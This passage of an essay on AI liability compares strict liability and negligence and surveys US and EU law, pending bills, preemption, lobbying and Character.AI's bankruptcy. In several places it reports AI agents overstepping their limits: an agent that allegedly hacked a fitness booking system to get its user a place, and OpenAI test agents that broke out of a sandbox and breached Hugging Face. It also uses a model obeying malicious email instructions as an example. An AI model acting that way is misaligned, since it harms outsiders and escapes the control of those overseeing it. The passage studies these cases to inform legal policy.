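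The right multiplier is hard to choose because a court would have to estimate how many victims never sued. A company may also be unable to pay $400 million. Weil wants extra damages for a different reason, to charge companies for near misses that could have been catastrophes.

### Developers, deployers and victims

Accidents with AI often depend on what several parties did. In the easiest case, any one of them could have prevented the accident alone, and liability should fall on whoever could have done so most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Suppose a model sometimes obeys malicious instructions in incoming emails. The developer could fix this for $5 million, while the 1,000 businesses that use the model could each screen their own email for $20,000, or $20 million in total. The developer should therefore be liable. But if one of those businesses gives the model unlimited access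 to its customers' bank accounts, that business should pay for the resulting losses, because it could have set a spending limit for almost nothing.

Often, several parties should take precautions, and dividing the damages between them can leave each with too little reason to act. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $100 million accident, and a developer and a deployer can each spend $3 million to lower that chance by four percentage points. If both do, the expected cost to society, including the precautions, falls from $10 million to $8 million. Now suppose they are strictly liable and each pays half the damages. Each precaution prevents $4 million of expected harm but saves the company that takes it only $2 million, which is less than it costs, so neither company takes it.

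A negligence rule works better here. If the deployer has been careful, a careless developer is the only party at fault and owes the full $100 million. Skipping the precaution saves the developer $3 million but exposes it to $6 million in expected damages. The deployer faces the same choice, so both take care. Strict liability can produce the same result if the two companies plan their precautions together, because they then share all the costs and savings.

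Victims can take precautions as well. A supplier that is sure of full compensation for scrambled records has no reason to keep backups. Courts usually respond by reducing or refusing compensation for victims who were careless. With this defence, strict liability can give both sides a reason to take care. But the court then has to decide how much care was reasonable for the victim, which partly depends on what the company could have done. Strict liability therefore loses much of its advantage in simplicity.

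### When contracts move the bill

A developer and a deployer can also agree by contract which of them bears the cost of liability. Coase's rancher and farmer bargain their way to the same herd size whichever of them is liable, and two companies negotiating a contract are much closer to that situation than a company and millions of strangers are. If the law made deployers pay for the flaw with the emails, they could demand a discount or a promise of reimbursement, and the developer would find it cheaper to spend the $5 million. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if anyone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI software had generated.

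This works only if the deployer understands the risk and can tell whether the developer has dealt with it. A developer with more bargaining power might use its standard terms to pass the cost of its legal liability to small customers, who can do nothing about the flaw. Some laws forbid such terms, and a contract between two companies cannot take away a third party's right to sue either of them.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models what happens when customers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that might harm the patient, and can buy an AI system's recommendation. Some recommendations are hallucinations, which are right only half the time, by luck. The doctor can pay to check a recommendation, but the check catches only some hallucinations.

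If a doctor is liable for mistakes made using an AI, the doctor checks its advice whenever doing so is worthwhile. But the developer doesn't invest in making the AI more accurate than existing technology, because it owes no damages and can't charge more for accuracy that nobody sees. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but the doctor has less reason to check, because following the AI's advice shifts the cost of a mistake to the developer. This can make doctors reckless. It can also lead them to avoid the AI altogether, if they worry about their reputation and know they won't bother to check.

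De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable can be better only if it leads the doctor to check the AI's recommendations and checking is worthwhile. Once the available technology is accurate enough, it is always better to make the developer liable. In their example, this happens when the AI has sound information about 65% of the time, which makes about 83% of its recommendations correct. Those numbers are invented, so we can learn little about real hospitals from the threshold. The more useful result is that the right rule can change as AI improves, so a law that sensibly makes professionals liable while AI needs constant checking may be a mistake a few years later.

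The paper also considers a compromise in which the developer pays if the doctor checked the AI's output and the doctor pays otherwise. Doctors would then check too much, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer, and courts would need a way to verify that a check took place. Another result is that the developer may invest less in accuracy when doctors are better at catching hallucinations, because fewer mistakes would get past them. The model assumes that the developer has no competitors and that everyone can pay what they owe.

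### Misuse and open weights

Users can do harm by mistake or on purpose. Developers can often guard against mistakes cheaply, since one change to the product can spare millions of people from having to be careful every time they use it. Deliberate misuse is harder to stop because criminals look for ways around each safeguard. The criminal could prevent the harm simply by not committing the crime, and so is the obvious person to hold liable. But criminals can be hard to find and rarely have $100 million to pay in damages.

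One solution is to make the user pay first and the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found in 2005 that this may be desirable when users lack money. If users could pay in full and see how much manufacturers had invested in safety, making only the users liable would be enough, because they would pay more for safer products.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a company that releases a powerful AI system without assessing how people might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Under negligence, the company could have to pay for the damage because it skipped the safeguards. Under strict liability, it would have to pay even if the criminal had defeated excellent safeguards. This extra liability is useful if it leads the company to invent better safeguards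 or hold back a system that is too dangerous to sell. Otherwise, it mainly raises the price for honest users.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, has to take most of its precautions before release. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't watch for misuse, fix a flaw or cut off a user, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, and users can remove the safeguards. It may not know who the users are, and if the model is free, it can't raise the price to cover expected damages. People who modify the model may be better placed to prevent some harms, but only the developer decides whether to publish it. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models.

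Strict liability would probably lead developers to withhold some open-weight models, including some that would do far more good than harm. Suppose a free model would bring its developer $3 million in publicity and other business, bring its users $50 million in benefits and cause $6 million of harm to others. Publishing it would make society $47 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would have to pay for the harm and would lose $3 million.

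### The dispute over innovation

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability could stop worthwhile AI development, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause while others enjoyed much of the benefit. This is more likely under strict liability than under negligence. Weil would address the problem by subsidizing the benefits separately.

Suppose the release in the earlier example, worth $5 million to the company, also brings $3 million of benefits to outsiders. It is now worth $8 million in total and costs society $6 million, so it should go ahead. Strict liability would stop it, because the company would bear the full $6 million and lose $1 million. Negligence would allow it, because the company wouldn't have to pay for the remaining $4 million of expected harm. But the company would also avoid paying that $4 million if the release did nothing for outsiders, which is why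 Weil calls this a poorly targeted subsidy. A $3 million grant for the useful release would make it profitable under strict liability, while a release with no benefit to outsiders would remain unprofitable.

Weil accepts that leniency could make sense if liability prevented more benefit to third parties than harm to them, and if the government had no better way to reward that benefit. He doubts this is true of AI, because developers may be able to reduce the risks a great deal without giving up much of the benefit. He also argues that the regulations van der Merwe and colleagues prefer would hold back at least as much innovation as liability for the same gain in safety, because officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax.

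Weil's logic is right, but a legislature could pass strict liability and never provide the matching subsidies, or provide them for the wrong projects. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, but concedes that people can reasonably dispute how well it has targeted them. How much innovation would be lost in the meantime is an empirical question.

The two sides also disagree about how well courts would handle these cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have enough technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. Expert witnesses could help, but many leading experts have close ties to the companies. Weil replies that this is a reason to prefer strict liability, under which the court doesn't have to judge the developer's care.

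The court also has to decide whether the AI system caused the injury, which is another concern for van der Merwe and colleagues. Shavell's analysis suggests that mistakes about causation do more damage under strict liability than under negligence. A strictly liable company that keeps paying for harm it didn't cause will spend too much on precautions or drop useful products. Under negligence, a company can avoid those payments by taking reasonable care, provided the court can recognise that care.

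Strict liability has a clearer advantage when the best precaution doesn't exist yet. Suppose that $1 million of research would produce a new test, and that using it would lower the chance of the $100 million accident from 4% to 1%. A strictly liable company would save $3 million in expected damages, so it would do the research. Under negligence, a company that already does the required $2 million of testing owes no damages, so the research would save it nothing. The discovery might even cost it money if courts began to require the new test.

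Van der Merwe and colleagues say that strict liability gives companies "especially clear" incentives to go beyond what regulators require, but that negligence can do so as well, because a company that ignores its industry's usual safety practices is likely to lose in court. This gives a company that has fallen behind a good reason to catch up, but gives a company much less reason to be the first to adopt a safer practice. Weil is wrong to say that van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that only strict liability encourages companies to do more than regulators require.

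Van der Merwe and colleagues themselves identify another weakness of negligence. A company may avoid investigating a danger, or writing down what it finds, because the record could later help a victim prove that it was careless. The alarm that OpenAI's staff received on June 27, before they let the hacking test continue, is the kind of record a victim's lawyer would want. A company with no monitoring tool would have had no alarm to explain, although a court might consider the lack of monitoring itself negligent. Under strict liability, a company can't avoid compensating victims by staying ignorant, which is why Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest it for certain risks. Alternatively, a law could require companies to investigate and treat the investigation as evidence of care.

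Neither rule does much to restrain a company that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is safe. It expects no damages, so it will be among the companies most eager to release. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to take certain basic precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, so that an optimistic company would also have to convince an insurer, whose own money would be at stake, that its model is safe.

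## Who pays today when an AI system does harm?

No US federal law settles who pays when an AI system harms someone. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the main AI-specific law Congress has passed is the Take It Down Act, which targets people who publish intimate images without consent. Most victims therefore have to rely on state negligence and product liability law, which judges developed for things like cars, drugs and machinery.

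### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but they often refuse to compensate a stranger who has only lost money. If a court treats the records scrambled by the bookkeeping agent as property, the supplier can claim for them. If it sees only a financial loss, the supplier may get nothing, however careless the developer was, and the developer again has no reason to pay for the extra testing.

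It is also hard to prove that a company fell short while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios he doubts that courts, as the law stands, will hold AI makers strictly liable if judges regard the technology as useful to society. A victim would then have to prove negligence in how the company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. More than a billion people use AI, so his doubt about strict liability fits the rule, which Shavell criticises, that strict liability is only for uncommon activities.

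The inner workings of a model are obscure, but a victim may not have to explain them. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer from the event that something was wrong with the car, without examining its data. This works because people agree that a careful driver stops at a red light. They agree much less about how a chatbot should respond when a user hints at despair, or how long a developer should test a model before letting it use a computer.

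VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that no other industry has warned so loudly about its own products, and that a victim's lawyer can read those warnings to a jury as proof that the company foresaw the danger. Punitive damages can depend on whether a company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. VandeHei and Allen therefore expect companies' lawyers to press executives to be less candid. Van der Merwe and colleagues had the same worry about internal investigations, but less candor from executives would also deprive the public of warnings. A company could reply that its candor and the safeguards it added show that it took care.

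### Is an AI system a product?

In a product liability case, the victim has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be a manufacturing error that makes one item differ from the rest, a flawed design, or an inadequate warning. Since every copy of a model is the same, most claims about AI concern its design or the lack of a warning.

Courts often call this strict liability, but it is usually milder than the strict liability in the economists' model. In many states, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. This is close to Learned Hand's test for negligence. A developer that has made every improvement worth its cost could win under either rule, even though its system still sometimes hurts people. It would then have no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how many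 copies to sell.

Product liability applies to an AI system only if a court accepts that the system is a product. Judges have been reluctant to apply product liability to information. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court decided that the book was a product but the ideas in it were not. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is software that a company designed, but it also produces words that nobody at the company wrote.

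Section 230, a federal law, often protects social media companies from liability for what their users post. VandeHei and Allen think it probably won't protect chatbot makers, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own system. They report that courts are starting to treat chatbots as products rather than speech, but the most important ruling so far was preliminary.

### The suits over users' deaths

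That ruling came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the service, killed himself. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

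Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and those of several other families, so we don't know whether she would have won. Settlements can compensate families and may frighten other companies into taking more care, but they don't establish what the law requires. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025), which is written for lawyers who defend manufacturers, reported that as of December 2025 no court had decided whether a chatbot company was liable for this kind of harm.

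In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. Axios now counts a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a "dangerous public nuisance". In the suicide cases, families also face an old rule that a person's decision to end their life breaks the chain of causation. Courts have made exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, but they have little experience applying them to conversations with software.

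The families in these cases are suing over harm to users. Harm to outsiders raises different problems, especially when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

### When nobody told the agent to break in

In Australia, a user asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The developer wanted the agent to be helpful, but it seems that neither the developer nor the user wanted it to hack the system.

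Laws against hacking are a poor fit for such cases. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July exploited numerous vulnerabilities in its systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and a person who did this would probably be breaking the law. But a court would look for intent by a person or company, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. Victims could argue that a company intends a result if it is practically certain to happen, but this would be hard to prove about a test that the company expected to contain.

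Employers have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, it would amount to strict liability. But the rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can commit one. A court could extend the rule by analogy, though Calo's comments suggest this is unlikely.

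Product liability might work in the fitness class case, because a company supplied the agent to a customer and courts allow bystanders to sue over defective products. It suits the Hugging Face breach less well, because OpenAI was testing its models internally and had not sold them or put them on the market.

That leaves negligence, where Hugging Face would have had a fairly strong case. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test of hacking, so it could hardly argue that hacking was unforeseeable. It had also received warnings in May and June. The harder question might be whether a court would compensate the kind of losses Hugging Face suffered.

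Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes some lawyers' suggestion that an agent's unpredictability breaks the link between a developer's carelessness and the harm. American courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact steps that led to it. A developer that gives a poorly tested agent access to the internet can foresee that the agent might break into a company's systems, without knowing which company or how.

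A California law, AB 316, bars companies and people that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. As the website Humanoid Liability explains, the law doesn't create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the victim shares the blame.

The person who lost a place in the fitness class will probably never sue, because the loss is too small. Public officials can sometimes act when victims don't. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face breach, and Axios sees this as a sign that they may investigate under laws on consumer protection, privacy or computer crime.

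### The new European rules

Some of these questions will be easier for European victims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

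A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

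One defence in the directive weakens the incentive to look for unknown dangers. A company can usually escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though national governments may remove this defence. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable company would have to pay in that case, so it would have a reason to add to the available knowledge. But the defence depends on what was known in the field, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance.

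A larger gap is that the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property and data used only for work. The supplier with the scrambled records, or a European company in Hugging Face's position, would instead have to use ordinary national laws, which mostly require proof of fault.

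In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make those claims easier too. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after concluding that governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. As a result, Europe has generous rules for consumers and much weaker ones for businesses harmed by someone else's agent.

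### Proposals to change who pays

American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several bills that would make it easier to sue AI companies. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley argued that parents can sue if a defective toy car injures their child, and asked why AI should be different (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, has written two model bills. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the institute's bill on catastrophes. The other is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

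| Proposal | Who would pay | For what harm | Who could sue | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it | Harm to a business or consumer | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | Negligent design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
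| Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers only | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Victims, including in class actions, and the attorney general | Strict liability |
| Institute's product bill | Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm | Harm from a defective frontier model | Anyone with a product liability claim under state law | The state's existing tests for a defect, with extra factors |

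Only the catastrophe bill would impose strict liability in the economists' sense. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly or by itself. But the rules would change abruptly at the bill's threshold for harm. If an accident did $1.1 billion of property damage, the developer would automatically owe all of it. If it did $900 million and hurt nobody, the victims would have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill also counts harm over any 12-month period, so many smaller accidents caused by one model could together cross the threshold. The Hugging Face breach seems to have been far too small to qualify.

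The same bill would make a developer that publishes a model's parameters strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that other people cause with the model or modified versions of it. This answers the objection that developers lose control of open-weight models after release, because it makes them consider the danger beforehand. But a court would have to decide what was foreseeable, and one of the main attractions of strict liability is that it avoids that kind of inquiry.

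The product bill would help victims in a different way. Developers would have to keep their test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that companies are rewarded for staying ignorant. This rule would reduce that reward, since a company that wrote nothing down could do worse in court than one that recorded its doubts. The court would also consider whether someone could realistically have stopped the model in time, so just having an off switch wouldn't be enough. A company couldn't escape liability merely by showing it had followed regulations or the industry's usual practice, so it would have more reason to adopt a better practice before its competitors do.

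According to the senators' own summary, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* has an unusual rule that would let a victim collect from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Suppose an American company builds a customer service agent on a Chinese open-weight model, and a flaw in the model hurts a customer. The company might have to pay for a flaw that it did not create and could not easily find. That seems harsh, but the rule would give businesses a reason to choose developers that can pay for their own mistakes.

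The summary's list of people who could sue doesn't include companies, even though the bill is supposed to cover harm to businesses. A supplier or a company like Hugging Face might therefore need an attorney general to act for it.

All three bills would restrict the use of contracts to avoid liability. The AI LEAD Act would strike out terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability, including terms between a developer and a deployer. The institute's bills would cancel any contract that makes another company cover a frontier developer's liability. This would protect small deployers with little bargaining power, but it would also prevent some sensible bargains, such as a large bank agreeing to bear the cost because it insists on using a model in a risky way.

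Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them. That would help the people whom markets protect least. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

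Some Republicans have also called for more liability. A discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September several senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, which they thought would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal penalties could affect managers in a way damages do not, because a company can pay damages for a manager but can't serve a prison sentence for them.

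Others want less liability. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that opposes holding developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability. Under such a rule, if a developer skipped cheap safeguards and a criminal took advantage of this, the developer would owe the victims nothing, and the criminal would probably be unable to pay them.

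### Federal rules that override state rules

Most American liability law comes from the states, so a federal law could override it, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire independent evaluators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

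Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports two objections to the draft. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the current minimum for state protections into a maximum. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive" audits.

The draft would not have stopped victims from suing. It would have preserved remedies under common law, the law made by judges, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A state could have lost its power to require a particular safety test, but its courts could still have made a company pay damages for skipping that test.

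Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, audits, and incident reports. This list is shorter than the earlier draft's, but the section on state law no longer has a three-year limit.

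The FRONTIER Act would leave in place any state law that applies generally and doesn't target AI developers, which should protect ordinary negligence and product liability claims. The Future of Life Institute's bills do target AI developers, so that exception would not cover them. A state could still argue that a duty to pay for harm isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting. That argument seems right to me for the catastrophe bill, but a developer might challenge the product bill's detailed provisions on testing.

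 This matters because a victim's lawyer would use the same records of testing that regulators want.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect what courts regard as reasonable care. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic cost of $1 billion, and a $10 million precaution would halve the chance of catastrophe. The model would meet the definition without the precaution, although skipping it would plainly be negligent by Hand's test. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care rather than proof. If they gave it too much weight here, the company could avoid paying for a catastrophe even though it had skipped the precaution.

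The president has also issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order doesn't address product liability.

### What the companies have asked for

AI companies have an interest in these rules, and some have made proposals. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

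Anthropic went further and drafted a federal bill. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026, and reported that the company had quietly been pitching it to lawmakers (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker in other respects. Evaluators could have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have needed a court's permission to block a dangerous model, and the court would have had to consider the harm to its developer.

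The draft apparently left private suits for damages in place. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". But Hashim reports that it would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Victims could have sued for damages after a disaster, though a state court could not have stopped the model beforehand. The power to stop a model matters much more than damages when money cannot repair the harm.

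*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Cimino said the company wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz was not persuaded. The high threshold for blocking a model looked to him like a choice to protect Anthropic's business.

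Amodei responded on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for text reflecting Anthropic's approach, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. His explanation is compatible with his public support for liability and for a law that could block dangerous models. It also means a company can give lawmakers a weaker proposal that its chief executive hasn't checked.

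### Changing the law instead of the product

The case for relying on owners assumes that the law stays fixed while companies decide how to respond to it. But a company facing a large bill for harm can try to change the law that makes it pay, as well as make its product safer.

Take the developer that can spend $2 million on testing to reduce the expected harm to outsiders from $10 million to $4 million. Under strict liability, each release costs it $6 million in testing and expected damages. Suppose it plans ten releases, and that $3 million of lobbying would certainly win an exemption from liability. The exemption would save it $60 million, because it would no longer pay for testing or damages, so the profit motive would lead it to lobby instead of test. Outsiders would suffer an extra $60 million of harm. After subtracting the $20 million saved on testing, society as a whole would lose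 $40 million, plus the cost of the lobbying.

Under negligence, a developer would gain less from lobbying for an exemption. A careful developer would already avoid damages, so an exemption would save it only the $20 million it spends on tests. This is awkward for supporters of strict liability, because the rule that restrains a company most also gives it the most to gain from repeal. Even a developer that takes every worthwhile precaution would have a reason to oppose strict liability.

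The people at risk are badly placed to resist because they are strangers with only a few dollars each at stake. They are as unlikely to follow a bill through Congress as they are to bargain with a developer. Federal preemption also makes lobbying more efficient, since one victory in Washington can replace fifty in the states.

Companies don't always win these contests, and they don't all want the same thing. The backlash against Anthropic's draft came within days and led to a promise of changes. Lawyers who earn fees from successful claims have a financial interest in keeping liability strong. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that with Washington in gridlock, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". Judges who develop the common law case by case are also harder to lobby than legislators. But lawmakers need technical advice to write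 a workable AI bill, and the companies it would govern have much of the expertise. Amodei says the leaked draft began when congressional offices asked Anthropic for help.

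## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay?

No liability rule can take more from a company than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is about to release a system with a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion), so the developer should take it. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so removing the risk is worth at most $100 million to it, and it will refuse to spend the $500 million.

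Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell found in 1986 that such companies take too little care. Negligence works somewhat better than strict liability here, as it does when some claims fail. The agent in the earlier example could do $100 million of damage, and $2 million of testing cuts the chance from 10% to 4%. A strictly liable developer would do the testing only if it had more than about $33 million to lose, while under negligence $20 million would be enough. In the trillion-dollar case neither rule works, because even a developer that is sure to be found negligent expects to lose only $100 million by skipping a $500 million precaution. Multiplying the damages, which can make up for victims who never sue, doesn't help when the company couldn't pay the original amount.

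Limited assets also distort the choice between risks. A 1% chance of $100 billion of harm is as bad on average as a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion. But a developer with $100 billion in assets expects to pay $1 billion for the first and only $100 million for the second, so it will prefer a design that risks the rarer, larger disaster. It also gains nothing from an emergency plan that would limit a $1 trillion disaster to $200 billion, because either would bankrupt it. And a developer can make itself harder to sue by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

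A company's inability to pay for the harm it causes matters more for AI if more of the danger lies in very large disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm comes from such disasters. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would disagree, but if Weil is right, ordinary damages don't address most of the expected harm.

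### What a high valuation is worth in a disaster

High valuations reduce the problem in theory. A developer worth $500 billion would break even on the precaution, and one worth $1 trillion would value it as highly as society does. The leading developers could also use money from share sales like Anthropic's to pay for much bigger accidents than most young companies could.

A company's market value is investors' estimate of what its future profits are worth, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the company has the cash to pay victims. After a trillion-dollar disaster, customers would leave, governments might ban the model, and nobody would want to lend the company money or buy its shares. The company might already have spent the cash it had raised on computing power.

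The prospect of losing all that value makes owners more careful even without a lawsuit. Suppose the disaster itself would destroy $80 billion of the developer's $100 billion value as customers and investors left. The owners would already have reason to spend up to $80 million to prevent it. A court could take only the remaining $20 billion, so liability would add at most $20 million to that amount. The total would still be $100 million, far less than the cost of the precaution.

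Victims would have a better chance of collecting from a company with income from outside AI. Google and Meta can support their AI work with advertising revenue, which would probably survive an AI disaster better than the income of a company that sells only AI. A government might also step in, either to rescue the company or to pay the victims. A company that counts on public money has less to lose, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard".

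### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, lost most of its value without any disaster on this scale. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023 and had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

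Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company was losing money anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It also cites a report that the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. A company in that position has little reason to fear large damages, because it may not survive long enough to pay them.

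The five families who settled in January at least also had a claim against Google, which could pay. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies didn't disclose the settlement terms. Others were still suing Character.AI in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. Character.AI then asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer gets the business without its debts, and people with claims must seek payment from the money the sale raises. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), the contract that the eventual buyer signed in November required the court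 to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed.

The same buyer won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The bids total about $52 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim would normally be paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and would share what remained with other creditors.

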